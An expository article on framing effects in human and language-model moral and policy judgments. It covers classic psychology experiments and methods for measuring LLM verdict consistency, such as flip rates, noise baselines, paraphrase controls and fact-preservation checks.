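# Do language models' moral and policy judgments stay the same when the same facts are given a different emphasis?

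## What is a framing effect, and when do two descriptions contain the same facts?

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by a change in the frame. Psychologists and political scientists have studied framing effects in people for decades. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually give moral or policy judgments when asked, and those judgments can show the same effects.

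Take a small dispute over a flat. Here is one account of it:

> A man lost his job in March and has missed three of his last twelve rent payments. He lives in the flat with his nine-year-old daughter. The owner, who pays for her mother's care home out of the rent, has given him notice to leave.

And here is another:

> A woman pays for her mother's care home out of the rent from a flat she owns. Her tenant, who lost his job in March and lives there with his nine-year-old daughter, has missed three of his last twelve payments. She has given him notice to leave.

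Both accounts contain every fact, but they differ in who comes first and whose troubles get a main clause. Asked whether the owner is doing wrong, readers of the first account could plausibly lean towards the tenant, and readers of the second towards the owner.

People bring disputes like this to language models, and organisations use models to sort complaints, assess applications and draft recommendations. Whoever writes the account often has a stake in the answer. The tenant would naturally write something like the first version and the owner something like the second, and neither would be lying. If the model's judgment changes with the emphasis, each of them gets a ruling in their own favour. When an office puts thousands of cases through one template, any slant in the template affects all of them.

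Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Psychology of Framing* that every message has to take some form. There is no unframed version to treat as correct, so a study of framing can only compare one version with another. How to interpret the comparison depends on what differs between the two.

### The disease problem

The best-known comparison uses two logically equivalent descriptions. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme, whose outcome was certain. A second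 group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 22 per cent chose the first programme.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by the reference point people measure from. The word "saved" leads readers to count gains, and "die" leads them to count losses. In both cases, each additional life adds a little less to how large the outcome feels. A square root can illustrate this flattening curve, though it isn't their formula and it leaves out their further claim that people also distort the probabilities. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so the certain option looks better. Counted in deaths, a certain loss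 of 400 weighs √400, or 20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 weighs two-thirds of √600, or about 16.3, so the gamble looks better.

Equivalence framing means describing the same thing in logically equivalent words. The standard objection to being swayed by it is that preferences between options should stay the same when only the wording changes. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to the relative height of two mountains, which should not reverse when the viewer moves. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, calls this requirement preference invariance and illustrates why it matters. If people favour an economic programme when told it will bring 95 per cent employment, but oppose it when told it will bring 5 per cent unemployment, nobody can work out whether they support it. A government that wanted to respect their wishes would have no basis for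 deciding whether to adopt it.

Framing effects are usually smaller than the one in the disease problem. Druckman ran the problem again with students and got much the same result, with 68 per cent choosing certainty in the "save" version and 24 per cent in the "die" version. He also ran versions that replaced the labels "Program A" and "Program B" with party names. The gap between the two wordings fell from 44 points to 15 when the certain programme carried the name of the student's own party, and to 11 when it carried the name of the opposing one. In his review of the psychological literature, Druckman also reports that the effect tends to disappear when people have to explain their choice, and that the wording and numbers of the original problem produce one of the strongest framing effects on record.

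### The rally, and a model of weights

Political arguments usually do more than relabel a single number. In the other main type of framing, which Druckman calls emphasis framing, a speaker stresses some of the considerations that bear on an issue. In his example, a hate group wants to hold a rally, and one newspaper treats the matter as a question of free speech while another treats it as a question of public safety. The two descriptions make different statements. A person who would allow the rally after reading the first newspaper and forbid it after reading the second is responding to a change in which consideration is prominent, rather than to a change of wording alone. Druckman therefore holds that emphasis effects do not violate preference invariance.

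Researchers often picture the process with a simple model of an attitude:

attitude = Σ v_i × w_i

Here v_i is the value the person assigns to consideration i, positive if it counts in favour and negative if it counts against, and w_i is the weight the person gives it. The weights add up to one. Suppose that, in deciding whether to allow the rally, free speech has a value of +4 and public safety has a value of −5. With a weight of 0.6 on speech and 0.4 on safety, the sum is 2.4 − 2.0 = +0.4, and the person would allow the rally. With the weights swapped, the sum is 1.6 − 3.0 = −1.4, and the person would not allow it. The verdict reverses even though the facts and the person's values for speech and safety stay the same.

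The verdict would reverse even without a full swap of the weights, because the sum crosses zero when the weight on speech falls from 0.6 to just below five-ninths, about 0.56. For someone who scores speech +9 and safety −1, the same swap lowers the sum from +5.0 to +3.0. This is a larger change than the first person's (2.0 against 1.8), but the verdict stays the same. A yes-or-no question would therefore detect an effect in the first person and miss it in the second, so how often verdicts flip in a study depends a good deal on how finely balanced its cases are.

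Some evidence suggests that people do something like this weighing. Druckman cites experiments by Nelson, Oxley and their colleagues in which readers of a frame thought deliberately about which consideration mattered more, rather than simply relying on whatever came to mind most easily. But the model is incomplete. Slothuus, in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, argues from experiments that issue frames work through different psychological processes in different people. A vivid account of past violence might, for instance, change the value for safety to −9.5 without changing the weights. That gives 2.4 − 3.8 = −1.4, the same result as the swap. An experimenter who sees only the verdict of a student or a language model cannot tell whether the frame changed the weights or the value.

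### Five kinds of change between two prompts

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. Two prompts about "the same case" can differ in at least five ways, and studies of model consistency often mix them. The dispute over the flat gives an example of each.

| Kind of change | One prompt | The other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Logically equivalent wording | "He has missed three of his last twelve payments." | "He has made nine of his last twelve payments." |
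| Same facts, different salience | The account that opens with the man's lost job | The account that opens with the mother's care home |
| Some facts left out | The full account | The account without the daughter |
| An interpretation or argument added | The full account | The full account, then: "Nobody should put a child out of her home over three payments." |
| A fact changed | "He lost his job in March." | "He walked out of his job in March." |

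Salience is how prominent a fact or consideration is in a text. Same-facts emphasis is a change in salience alone, where both versions contain every fact and differ only in order, space, detail, tone or viewpoint. It is the narrowest form of emphasis framing and bears most directly on whether a judge is consistent.

A reversal means something different in each row. If the verdict on the owner changes between "missed three" and "made nine", the change is hard to justify. If it changes when the daughter is left out of the story, the judge may have answered well on the evidence supplied, because a whole term is missing from the weighted sum. An added argument gives the judge another reason to consider, and it may be a good one. A man who walked out of his job is in a different position from a man who lost it, and a judge whose answer could never change with that difference would be stable only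 because it ignored relevant facts.

Some pairs of descriptions are hard to assign to a single row of the table. "Walked out of" is barely longer than "lost" and could easily be mistaken for a change of style. Survey researchers have long had the same problem. Druckman reports that in the mid-1970s between 44 and 48 per cent of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22 per cent would "forbid" it. Most people would probably accept that the two mean the same thing. The equivalence is more doubtful for "poor people" and "people on welfare". People favour more government assistance for the former and oppose it for the latter, but many poor people are not on welfare, so the two questions may well concern different groups. That would put the pair in the last row of the table, not the first.

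Adding detail can also change the facts. A sentence about the daughter's school friends in the building would make her more prominent, but it would also add a fact, however small. To change only the emphasis, a writer has to make her more prominent using facts that both versions contain.

Two accounts that assert the same facts in a different order are logically equivalent, but the change of order is still better classed as emphasis framing than as equivalence framing. Druckman classifies a similar case this way. In one survey, only 36 per cent of Americans would let Communist reporters work in the United States, but the figure was 73 per cent among people who had first answered a question about letting American reporters work in a Communist country. The question about Communist reporters was word for word the same. Druckman nevertheless places the result closer to emphasis framing, because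 the earlier question brings up a new consideration, even-handedness, which the later one doesn't contain. The same reasoning applies to the flat. "Missed three" and "made nine" are two labels for one fact, whereas moving the care home to the opening line changes which fact the reader meets first, and therefore which claim on the judge's sympathy stands out.

### The dispute over the word

Some researchers would deny that the rally involves framing. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, want the field to return to defining framing by equivalence. They object mainly that experiments on emphasis usually change the content the audience receives. If one group reads the case for free speech and another reads the case for public safety, their opinions may differ simply because one text made a better argument, an effect researchers already call persuasion.

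They also object that heavy coverage and framing work through different mechanisms. Heavy coverage of a topic makes it come to mind more easily for more or less everyone who sees it. A frame in their stricter sense calls up a way of interpreting the information, so it works only on people who already have an interpretation that fits. They argue that studies that treat the two as the same make framing look more widespread and more powerful than it is.

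*Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) sets out two replies from defenders of the broader usage. The first is that experiments on emphasis come closer to real politics, because politicians and journalists usually choose which side of an issue to talk about rather than restate one figure in two ways. The second is that logically equivalent sentences may still convey different information. A speaker who mentions that two-thirds of voters support a policy probably likes the policy better than a speaker who mentions that one-third oppose it, and listeners can pick this up. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" matches "400 people will die" only if the reader takes 200 to mean exactly 200 and assumes that everyone else dies.

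The narrower usage would also exclude most of the frames studied in political communication experiments, since a review by Brugman and a colleague found that about nine in ten were emphasis frames. In *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm*, McLeod, Choung and colleagues (2022) would keep the variety and classify frames by whether they occur in single words, assertions, arguments or the narrative as a whole. As a fallback, even Cacciatore and colleagues say that researchers should at least specify which type of framing they mean.

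The critics seem right about the evidence but less convincing about the word "framing". A prompt that adds an argument for one side tests something other than emphasis. But the complaint has much less force against same-facts emphasis, where both readers receive the same information and only its presentation varies. This is close to the definition of framing that Cacciatore and colleagues prefer. Brugman's point about speakers still applies, because an account of the dispute that opens with the mother's care home probably comes from the owner, and a careful reader might draw conclusions from that.

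## What happens to people's opinions when opposing frames meet?

When a newspaper treats a hate group's rally as a matter of free speech, its readers will usually also hear about the risk to public safety from a rival paper, a mayor or a neighbour. Most framing experiments give each person only one side of the issue, so they measure a frame's effect in the absence of an opposing one.

The rally example comes from experiments of this one-sided kind. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (1997), Nelson, Clawson and Oxley showed each participant one of two local news stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, the American white supremacist organisation. One story presented the rally as a free speech issue, the other as a disruption of public order. Participants who watched the free speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan.

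A second experiment tested whether a news story's frame affects opinions simply by bringing an idea to mind or by changing how much the idea seems to matter. Nelson and colleagues measured how quickly people recognised words connected with each theme and asked how important the competing values were. The frame made no clear difference to recognition speed, but it did change the importance people gave to public order, which fits the view that frames shift the weight people give to competing values.

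### Hearing both sides

Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, objected that one-sided experiments leave out the defining feature of democratic politics, that opponents answer each other. Their survey experiments covered two issues. The first was a rally by an extremist group, again with free speech on one side and public safety on the other. The second was government spending on poor people, where one argument stressed a better chance to get ahead and the other stressed higher taxes. Some respondents heard one side's argument, some heard the other's, and some heard both.

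Either argument alone moved people towards the side it favoured. When people heard both, the two effects largely cancelled out. Their answers also followed their own principles more closely, so people who valued freedom over order were more likely to allow the rally, and those who valued order more were more likely to oppose it.

That last finding matters because the average opinion can return to the middle in more than one way. Everyone might drift back to a lukewarm position, or people might split between the two sides according to the values they already held, and the average could be the same in both cases. Sniderman and Theriault's evidence suggests that people split according to their values. They drew the optimistic conclusion that a debate helps people find the side that fits their values, whereas a single frame can lead them away from it.

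But their opposing arguments were fairly evenly matched. Two such frames cancel out only if they have about equally strong effects. In real debates, one side may have a much better argument, or a worse argument but more money to repeat it.

### Strong frames and loud ones

Chong and Druckman (2007) tried to distinguish between these possibilities in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*. They used two issues, a proposal to manage urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally, and their participants included students and other adults.

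Before the main experiments, they asked a separate set of people to rate which side each possible frame favoured and how persuasive it was on its own, which they call the frame's strength. For the urban growth plan, the strong frame in favour was preserving open space, and the strong frame against was the economic cost, since limits on building can make housing more expensive. The weak frames were that the plan would build a stronger sense of community, in favour, and that ordinary voters lacked the competence to decide such a technical matter, against. For the rally, the strong frames were free speech and public safety.

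Chong and Druckman then varied the mix of frames that participants saw. Some saw one or more frames from only one side, some saw one frame from each side, and others saw one side's case more often than the other's. The researchers also varied the frames' strength, so they could test a single strong frame against a weak one, or against a weaker case that participants saw twice.

A frame's strength affected opinion more than its repetition did. A strong frame alone moved opinion towards its side, while a weak frame alone did little, even when repeated. Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to leave opinion in between, much as Sniderman and Theriault would expect. When a strong frame competed with a weak one, opinion usually moved towards the strong frame's side, so competition changed the influence of framing but did not remove it.

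To explain this pattern, Chong and Druckman describe three conditions for a frame to work. The consideration it emphasizes must be *available*, meaning that the person already has it in memory and understands it. A frame that only alludes to a connection between building limits and house prices will have little effect on someone who has never connected the two. The consideration must also be *accessible*, meaning that it is ready to come to mind when the person makes the judgment. Finally, it may have to seem *applicable*, meaning that the person thinks it is relevant to the issue and has some force.

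Chong and Druckman expect people to make that last judgment mainly when they are motivated to think about the issue, or when opposing considerations prompt a comparison. This limits the power of repetition. Hearing about voter competence twice makes the idea easier to recall but doesn't make it a better reason, and ease of recall counts for less once an opposing frame has prompted the reader to compare reasons. Chong and Druckman add in their review article *Framing Theory*, also from 2007, that repetition has more effect on people who know little about the issue, while knowledgeable people are more likely to compare the strength of the competing frames.

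In the experiments, a weak frame could also backfire when paired with a strong one, leaving people further from the weak frame's side than the strong frame alone would have. The dispute over the flat suggests how this could happen. Suppose a reader learns that the tenant has lost his job and has a nine-year-old daughter, then hears only one point in the owner's defence, that the tenant keeps a bicycle in the hallway. The reader may reasonably suspect that the owner has no better reason, and end up more sympathetic to the tenant than if the owner had offered no defence. If readers simply added up the considerations, the bicycle would have helped the owner a little.

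The finding about strength is somewhat circular. A strong frame is by definition one that people rate as persuasive, so it is unsurprising that strong frames persuade other people. The comparison with repetition and the backfire are more informative, because the ratings alone would not have predicted either.

A frame can be persuasive without being sound. In *Framing Theory*, Chong and Druckman warn that a strong frame can rest on exaggeration, lies or prejudice, so when the stronger frame prevails in a debate, people may not have chosen the better case. This weakens the optimistic reading of Sniderman and Theriault's result, because one of the competing frames may be a frightening falsehood and the other a dull truth.

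The timing of the frames also matters. In these experiments people saw the opposing frames together, but in a campaign they may see them weeks apart. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that people who saw frames at different times typically gave too much weight to the most recent one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who formed a definite opinion while reading the first message changed their views less. Opposing frames that cancel out when read together may therefore not do so when read weeks apart.

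### Competition between equivalent descriptions

These experiments all concern emphasis framing. In *Political Preference Formation*, Druckman (2004) gave participants decision problems such as the disease problem to test whether competition would also weaken equivalence framing.

Some participants read one version of each problem and answered. Others read one version and then the opposite description of the same options, which Druckman calls counter-framing. A third set discussed the problems before answering, in small groups where members had either all read the same version or read different ones.

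People who read a single version showed the usual framing effects. Counter-framing greatly reduced these effects, and so did discussion in the mixed groups. Discussion among people who had all read the same version reduced them less. This makes sense if discussion works by exposing people to the other description, since a group whose members all read about deaths has nobody to point out that 200 people would live.

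Seeing both frames probably works differently when they are equivalent than it did in the rally experiments. A reader who sees "200 people will be saved" next to "400 people will die" can work out by subtraction that both sentences describe the same programme, which leaves nothing to weigh. When free speech is set next to public safety, the reader still has to decide between them, because both considerations are real. Competition between frames could therefore remove an equivalence effect entirely in an attentive reader, but in a dispute over emphasis it can only supply the missing considerations.

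Thinking about other ways to describe a case seems to reduce framing effects less than reading another description does. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave professional philosophers a version of the disease problem, along with trolley problems, which ask whether one may kill one person to save several. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different ways of describing the case. The framing effects did not shrink, even among participants who reported expertise on these issues, and philosophers were no less susceptible than other academics. The participants and procedures differ from Druckman's, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people are bad at coming up with the opposing frame themselves.

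### The average size of the effects

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on the issue and wording the researchers chose. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, gives a better idea of the typical size of a framing effect. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing.

Amsalem and Zoizner found that frames had medium-sized effects on people's political attitudes and emotions across all contexts, but small effects in more realistic experiments, where frames competed. Effects on behaviour were negligible. They conclude that politicians and other elites can influence citizens by framing issues, but only to a limited extent, and that citizens are more competent than some scholars have supposed.

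The difference between medium and small effects agrees with the individual experiments, but it is only a rough measure of what competition does. Experiments with competing frames may also differ from one-sided experiments in their issues, participants or strength of frames. And a small average effect can include both evenly matched debates in which opinions barely changed and lopsided ones in which the stronger frame changed many people's opinions.

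### Moral judgments

Other research examines judgments of right and wrong. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants in all. Valence frames are equivalence frames that describe the options by their good outcomes in one version and by their bad outcomes in the other. The two versions of a scenario had to have the same expected value, and the paper excluded experiments that changed a fact, such as by putting fifteen workers on the trolley track instead of five.

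McDonald and colleagues report effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary within a group. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and one of about 0.5 is medium. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a d of 0.5 would be a difference of 0.75 points.

Most of the experiments showed each person only one version. In those experiments, the average effect was d = 0.50, in the same direction as in the original disease problem. That problem is the most famous demonstration, and its effect was more than twice the average, with a d between 1.2 and 1.4 depending on the conversion method.

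Even that average is probably too high. McDonald and colleagues searched only the published literature, and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect than ones that don't. They found signs of this publication bias, and when they corrected for it statistically, d fell to 0.22, which they describe as small but still significant.

An effect size d is hard to compare with the yes-or-no verdicts common in studies of language models, so it helps to convert it into a gap between the two groups in the share of people who say yes. Suppose that people's leanings on a question follow a bell curve, that anyone above a cut-off says yes, and that the two frames shift the whole curve equally far in opposite directions. The size of the gap then depends on where the cut-off falls.

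| Human result | d | Gap in "yes" answers if the question splits people evenly | Gap if 90 per cent would say yes without a frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments, as published | 0.50 | 20 points | 9 points |
| Moral judgments, corrected for publication bias | 0.22 | 9 points | 4 points |

The gaps are illustrative, but under the assumptions just given, the same underlying effect can look more than twice as large on a finely balanced dilemma as on a lopsided one. A fair comparison between people and a model therefore needs the same cases, or at least cases that are equally hard to decide.

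These gaps do not show how many individuals would change their minds. An earlier meta-analysis by Demaree-Cotton (2016) concluded that moral intuitions are fairly reliable because about 80 per cent of them stay the same when the frame changes. McDonald and colleagues object that this figure comes from subtracting the proportions in two separate groups, so it hides differences between people and does not give the chance that the frame determines a randomly chosen person's judgment.

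Suppose 60 per cent of one group approve of an act under the positive wording, and 40 per cent of another group approve under the negative wording. The 20-point gap could mean that 20 per cent of people would switch from approval to disapproval under the negative wording and everyone else would keep the same verdict. But the gap would also be 20 points if 60 per cent of people approved only under the positive wording and the other 40 per cent approved only under the negative wording, in which case everyone's verdict would depend on the frame. Subtracting one approval rate from the other therefore gives the smallest possible share of people whose verdicts would change, but not the largest.

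To find the true share, researchers have to ask the same people both versions. Only 19 of the 109 articles contributed such results, which McDonald and colleagues analysed separately. One drawback of this design is that human participants may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent.

Philosophers care about the size of these effects because moral intuitionists hold that some moral judgments need no support from argument. If a process of judgment gives contrary verdicts on two equivalent descriptions, at least one verdict must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which. McDonald and colleagues argue that a process that does this too often needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it. How often is too often depends on the stakes, and they leave the threshold as a moral question that experiments cannot settle.

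Their result does not settle how people respond when the emphasis changes but the facts don't, either. They treat changes in the order of scenarios as a different kind of framing effect and exclude them from the pooled figure, although several experiments since Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) have found that order changes moral verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers also showed order effects, and the waiting period did not reduce those either. But changing which dilemma comes first still differs from retelling a single dispute with the care home in the opening line, so 0.22 is at best a rough human benchmark for that case.

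## How can a test tell a framing effect from noise or from a changed fact?

Researchers can give a language model both versions of a dispute in separate conversations and compare the verdicts directly, because the model, unlike a human participant, doesn't remember its first answer unless someone supplies it. But a model's output is partly random and sensitive to small changes in wording, so some verdicts would change even without any framing. A test therefore has to measure how much the verdicts change and how much of that change is due to the frame.

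### Four measures

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict differs between two versions:

flip rate = cases with different verdicts / all cases

This counts a change in either direction. To see whether verdicts move towards the side that the frame favours, researchers put them on a scale and subtract one average from the other:

directional difference = mean stance under one frame − mean stance under the other

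On a yes-or-no question, yes can count as 1 and no as 0. If a model blames the owner of the flat in 70 per cent of answers to the tenant's version and 45 per cent of answers to the owner's version, the directional difference is 25 percentage points.

Another measure compares whole distributions of answers, which researchers get by running each version many times. The total variation distance is

distance = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|

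where p_k is the share of runs that give answer k under one version and q_k is the share under the other. Suppose a model sides with the tenant in 95 per cent of runs on one version and 60 per cent on the other. The distance is 0.35, yet the majority verdict stays the same. If the share goes from 51 to 49 per cent, the majority verdict flips at a distance of only 0.02.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, give the formula both with and without the factor of one half, and describe their threshold for a large shift, 0.3, as a move of 30 points. But they report standard deviations above 0.7 for this measure. With the half, the measure runs from 0 to 1, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5. They must have calculated those figures without the half, so their threshold probably marks a move of 15 points.

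Normalised entropy describes how unsettled a model is about a single version:

normalised entropy = −(1 / log K) × Σ p_k log p_k

Normalised entropy measures how evenly a model's verdicts are split when the same case is run repeatedly. It is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if the runs divide evenly among all the possible verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used it on disputes from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They ran a sample of the disputes 15 times each, with five possible verdicts, so a split of twelve runs to three gives 0.31. They estimated that when someone altered the text, the verdict had a 15 to 25 per cent chance of changing for a dispute with an entropy of about 0.05, and a 35 to 55 per cent chance for one with an entropy of 0.4. Normalised entropy can therefore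 show how finely balanced a study's cases are for a given model.

### Ruling out other explanations

Running the identical prompt again measures the noise floor, which is how often the answer flips when nothing has changed. Without it, researchers may mistake random flips for an effect of the frame. Some try to avoid the problem by turning off the randomness in the model's word choice. This makes the answers repeatable, but it also hides which cases were close. Elkins and Chun (2026) found in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* that turning it off did not make models less sensitive to whether a question contained "should" or "should not".

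The noise floor and the flip rate have to be counted in the same way. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, trivial edits flipped 8.2 per cent of DeepSeek V3's verdicts, which is less than the model's noise floor of 13.4 per cent. This is probably because the floor counts every dispute on which three runs were not unanimous, whereas a flip is counted only when one new answer differs from the majority of those three. If a model gives its minority verdict 10 per cent of the time, three runs will disagree in 27 per cent of cases, but a fourth run will differ from the majority in only about 12 per cent. With two possible verdicts, a floor counted in the same way as flips would be between a third and two-thirds of the published one. The average floor for the study's four models would then be between about 3 and 6 per cent, so the conclusion that the effect of trivial edits (7.5 per cent) falls largely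 within the noise seems too strong.

A paraphrase baseline measures how often a model's verdicts change when only the wording changes and no frame is added. It helps a test distinguish a response to emphasis from a general sensitivity to wording. When Hwang and colleagues retold options more vividly, one Llama model changed 17.4 per cent of its verdicts, but plain paraphrases changed 18.5 per cent, so the first figure is not evidence of a framing effect.

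The size of the baseline depends on how much the paraphrase changes the text. *Silent Arbitration* (2026), which tests how models handle conflicting instructions of equal authority, reports an average distance of 0.283 between three ways of presenting the conflict and 0.032 between paraphrases. But those paraphrases changed just a connecting phrase, which is a much smaller edit than most frames make. Hwang and colleagues translated the text into another language and back. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, which kept a rewrite only if two judges both agreed that it preserved the meaning and the constraints of the task, read naturally and changed the wording substantially.

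Researchers can also paraphrase the frames themselves. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), a study of gain and loss wording, conversational rewrites produced the same average shift as the original templates. An effect that persists across paraphrases is unlikely to come from one oddly worded sentence.

Frames that add emotional detail also make the prompt longer, and the extra length might change the answer whatever the added text says. A test can control for this by comparing the emotional text with neutral text of similar length. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, which tests loan and other rule-bound decisions, Chun and Elkins (2026) kept the neutral passages within 10 per cent of the length of the emotional ones. When two versions give the same facts with different emphasis, they should be about equally long.

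Option labels can hide a framing effect as well as imitate one. A model that always chose option A would have a flip rate of zero under every frame, but swapping the labels would reverse its verdicts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of the options flipped 14.3 per cent of one model's verdicts on highly ambiguous moral dilemmas. Further training cut this to 6.6 per cent but made the model slightly more likely to accept a user's framing, so steadiness under one kind of change is poor evidence of steadiness under another.

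A test should also use frames that push in both directions, because verdicts can drift one way whatever the frame. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added sentences meant to make the narrator look guilty, and found 1,330 more changes towards blaming the narrator than away from it. But sentences meant to clear the narrator also produced 466 more changes towards blame than away from it, probably partly because the models had cleared most narrators to begin with, so random changes were more likely to go towards blame. The direction of the added sentence therefore accounts only for the difference between the two figures, which is 864 verdicts out of roughly 35,000 for each kind of sentence.

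A changed verdict is a framing effect only if both versions state the same facts, so researchers need to check that the facts match. They also need a case where the verdict should change, to catch models whose verdicts don't depend on most of the text. For example, Chun and Elkins raised a loan applicant's credit score from 672 to 700 where the rules required at least 680.

### Three results from one invented test

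Suppose a researcher gives a model 200 disputes, each with two possible verdicts (the numbers here are invented). The model first judges a plain account of each dispute. The researcher then tosses a coin to choose one of the verdicts, and writes a version that emphasises it and a paraphrase that emphasises neither. The table counts how often the model's verdict on each of these versions differs from its verdict on the plain account.

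| Version | Flips towards the option picked by the coin | Flips away from it | All flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Frame | 48 | 12 | 60 |

The flip rate under the frame is 60 out of 200, or 30 per cent. This is how often someone given the framed version would get a different verdict from someone given the plain one.

Paraphrasing alone flips 15 per cent of judgments, and changing the frame flips 30 per cent. The 15-point difference measures how much instability emphasis adds beyond ordinary rewording.

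The directional effect is (48 − 12) / 200, or 18 percentage points. That is how much a tenant or an owner could expect to gain, on average, by writing the account themselves.

The directional effect is larger than the excess in flips because the two measures treat flips away from the frame's side differently. Because of the coin toss, the model should already have favoured the chosen option in about 100 of the disputes, where its verdict could only move away. In the other 100 or so, it could only move towards that option. Compared with the paraphrase, the frame produced 33 more flips towards its side and 3 fewer away from it. Those 3 fewer flips lower the excess in flips to 33 − 3 = 30 but raise the directional effect to 33 + 3 = 36.

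The coin toss matters because, if the researcher had always emphasised the option that the model had rejected, every flip would have counted as a move towards the frame's side, including all 30 caused by the paraphrase. Rewording alone would then have produced an apparent directional effect of 15 points. Hwang and colleagues set their frames against the model's first verdict in this way, so they have to rely on the comparison with paraphrases, rather than the direction of the flips, to separate emphasis from noise.

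Studies also differ in which accounts they compare. The 18-point difference is between a framed account and a plain one. If two frames each moved verdicts by 18 points in opposite directions, a study comparing those frames with each other would report a 36-point difference. A reader comparing the two studies could easily conclude that the second model was twice as suggestible.

Decisions can also flip almost equally often in both directions. Chun and Elkins found 194 changed decisions in 6,734 pairs, about 88 one way and 106 the other, for a net shift of roughly 0.3 percentage points. Random flips tend to cancel in a directional difference if they are equally likely both ways, but they always add to a flip rate or a distance, because neither can fall below zero. Elkins and Chun therefore simulated the value their sensitivity index would have if framing had no effect, and subtracted it.

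### What the answer format hides

The elicitation format is the way a test asks for the verdict, such as a forced choice, a rating scale or free text. A forced choice makes a model take a position even when it would otherwise hedge. Suppose a model thinks the tenant and the owner both have a point. If it has to pick one, it may pick the tenant after one account and the owner after the other, although its free-text answers would have been much the same. A forced choice can also hide a framing effect. If a frame moved the model from "the owner is clearly wrong" to "this is hard to say", a forced choice would record no change.

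Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared formats on unaltered disputes. When they gave the models only the text, 21 per cent of the replies contained no verdict, compared with 2 per cent or less in two formats that required one. With the text alone, 9.2 per cent of replies blamed only the narrator, compared with 38.2 per cent in their standard forced-choice format. Elkins and Chun had people read a sample of answers to moral dilemmas, and the readers found that 38 per cent of those the binary format counted as endorsing an action did not endorse it.

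Free-text answers avoid a forced choice only if the reader can recognise a hedge. Researchers often use another model, known as a judge, to classify the answers. When Elkins and Chun tried GPT-4o-mini as a judge, it agreed with the human labels 81 per cent of the time, but it never used the categories for abstaining. A newer model also sorted every answer into for or against. Overall agreement was still fairly high because only 23 of the 198 answers were hedges or refusals. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's judge made the opposite mistake. In a validation sample, it found no verdict in 40 per cent of replies, while the two human readers found none in 15 to 19 per cent, so the study's figure of 21 per cent is probably somewhat high.

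When models judge free-text answers, the average directional shift in score is usually a more reliable measure of framing than the number of answers that switch sides. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) had three models score answers to political questions on a five-point scale. Depending on the judge, between 7.8 and 20.5 per cent of answers switched sides when the terminology changed, but the judges' estimates of the average effect differed from the panel's combined estimate by only about 0.09 of a point. A slightly different judge can put an answer near the middle of the scale on the other side, which changes the count of reversals but barely affects the mean.

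### Checking that the facts are the same

Most large studies have a model write the altered versions, because writing tens of thousands by hand is impractical. A person or a program then has to check that each version keeps the original facts.

Hwang and colleagues had a model rate each rewrite from 1 to 5 on how well it kept the facts. A rewrite passed with a 3, which by their definition allows one or two peripheral details to be added or removed. Average scores were 4.4 or above, but the model's scores correlated less strongly with human scores on this criterion (0.62) than on the other three.

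A rewrite can receive the maximum score on every criterion and still change the facts. In one of their examples, the narrator could prevent a catastrophe by sacrificing someone's child, with grave harm to the child and the family. The top-scoring rewrite calls the sacrifice "the one action" that will work and no longer mentions the family. Whether there is an alternative is close to the most important fact in such a dilemma, so it would be reasonable for a model's verdict to change if there were none. Another top-rated rewrite changed a community's "immediate needs" to "enduring needs".

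Human audits are also imperfect, because people overlook different things. Two reviewers read 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's altered disputes, and both said that every one preserved the core conflict, which is a looser standard than keeping the facts identical. When asked about unintended changes, one reviewer flagged 19 texts and the other flagged 8. Their published rate of agreement implies that only one text was flagged by both, about what chance would produce. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even their content-preserving rewrites can subtly change who seems to have acted, or how deliberately.

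The neutral edits used to set the baseline can also change the facts by accident. One of the edits that van Nuenen and Sachdeva classed as trivial removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a dispute about body image. If a neutral edit removes relevant facts, it raises the baseline and makes the framing effect look smaller than it is.

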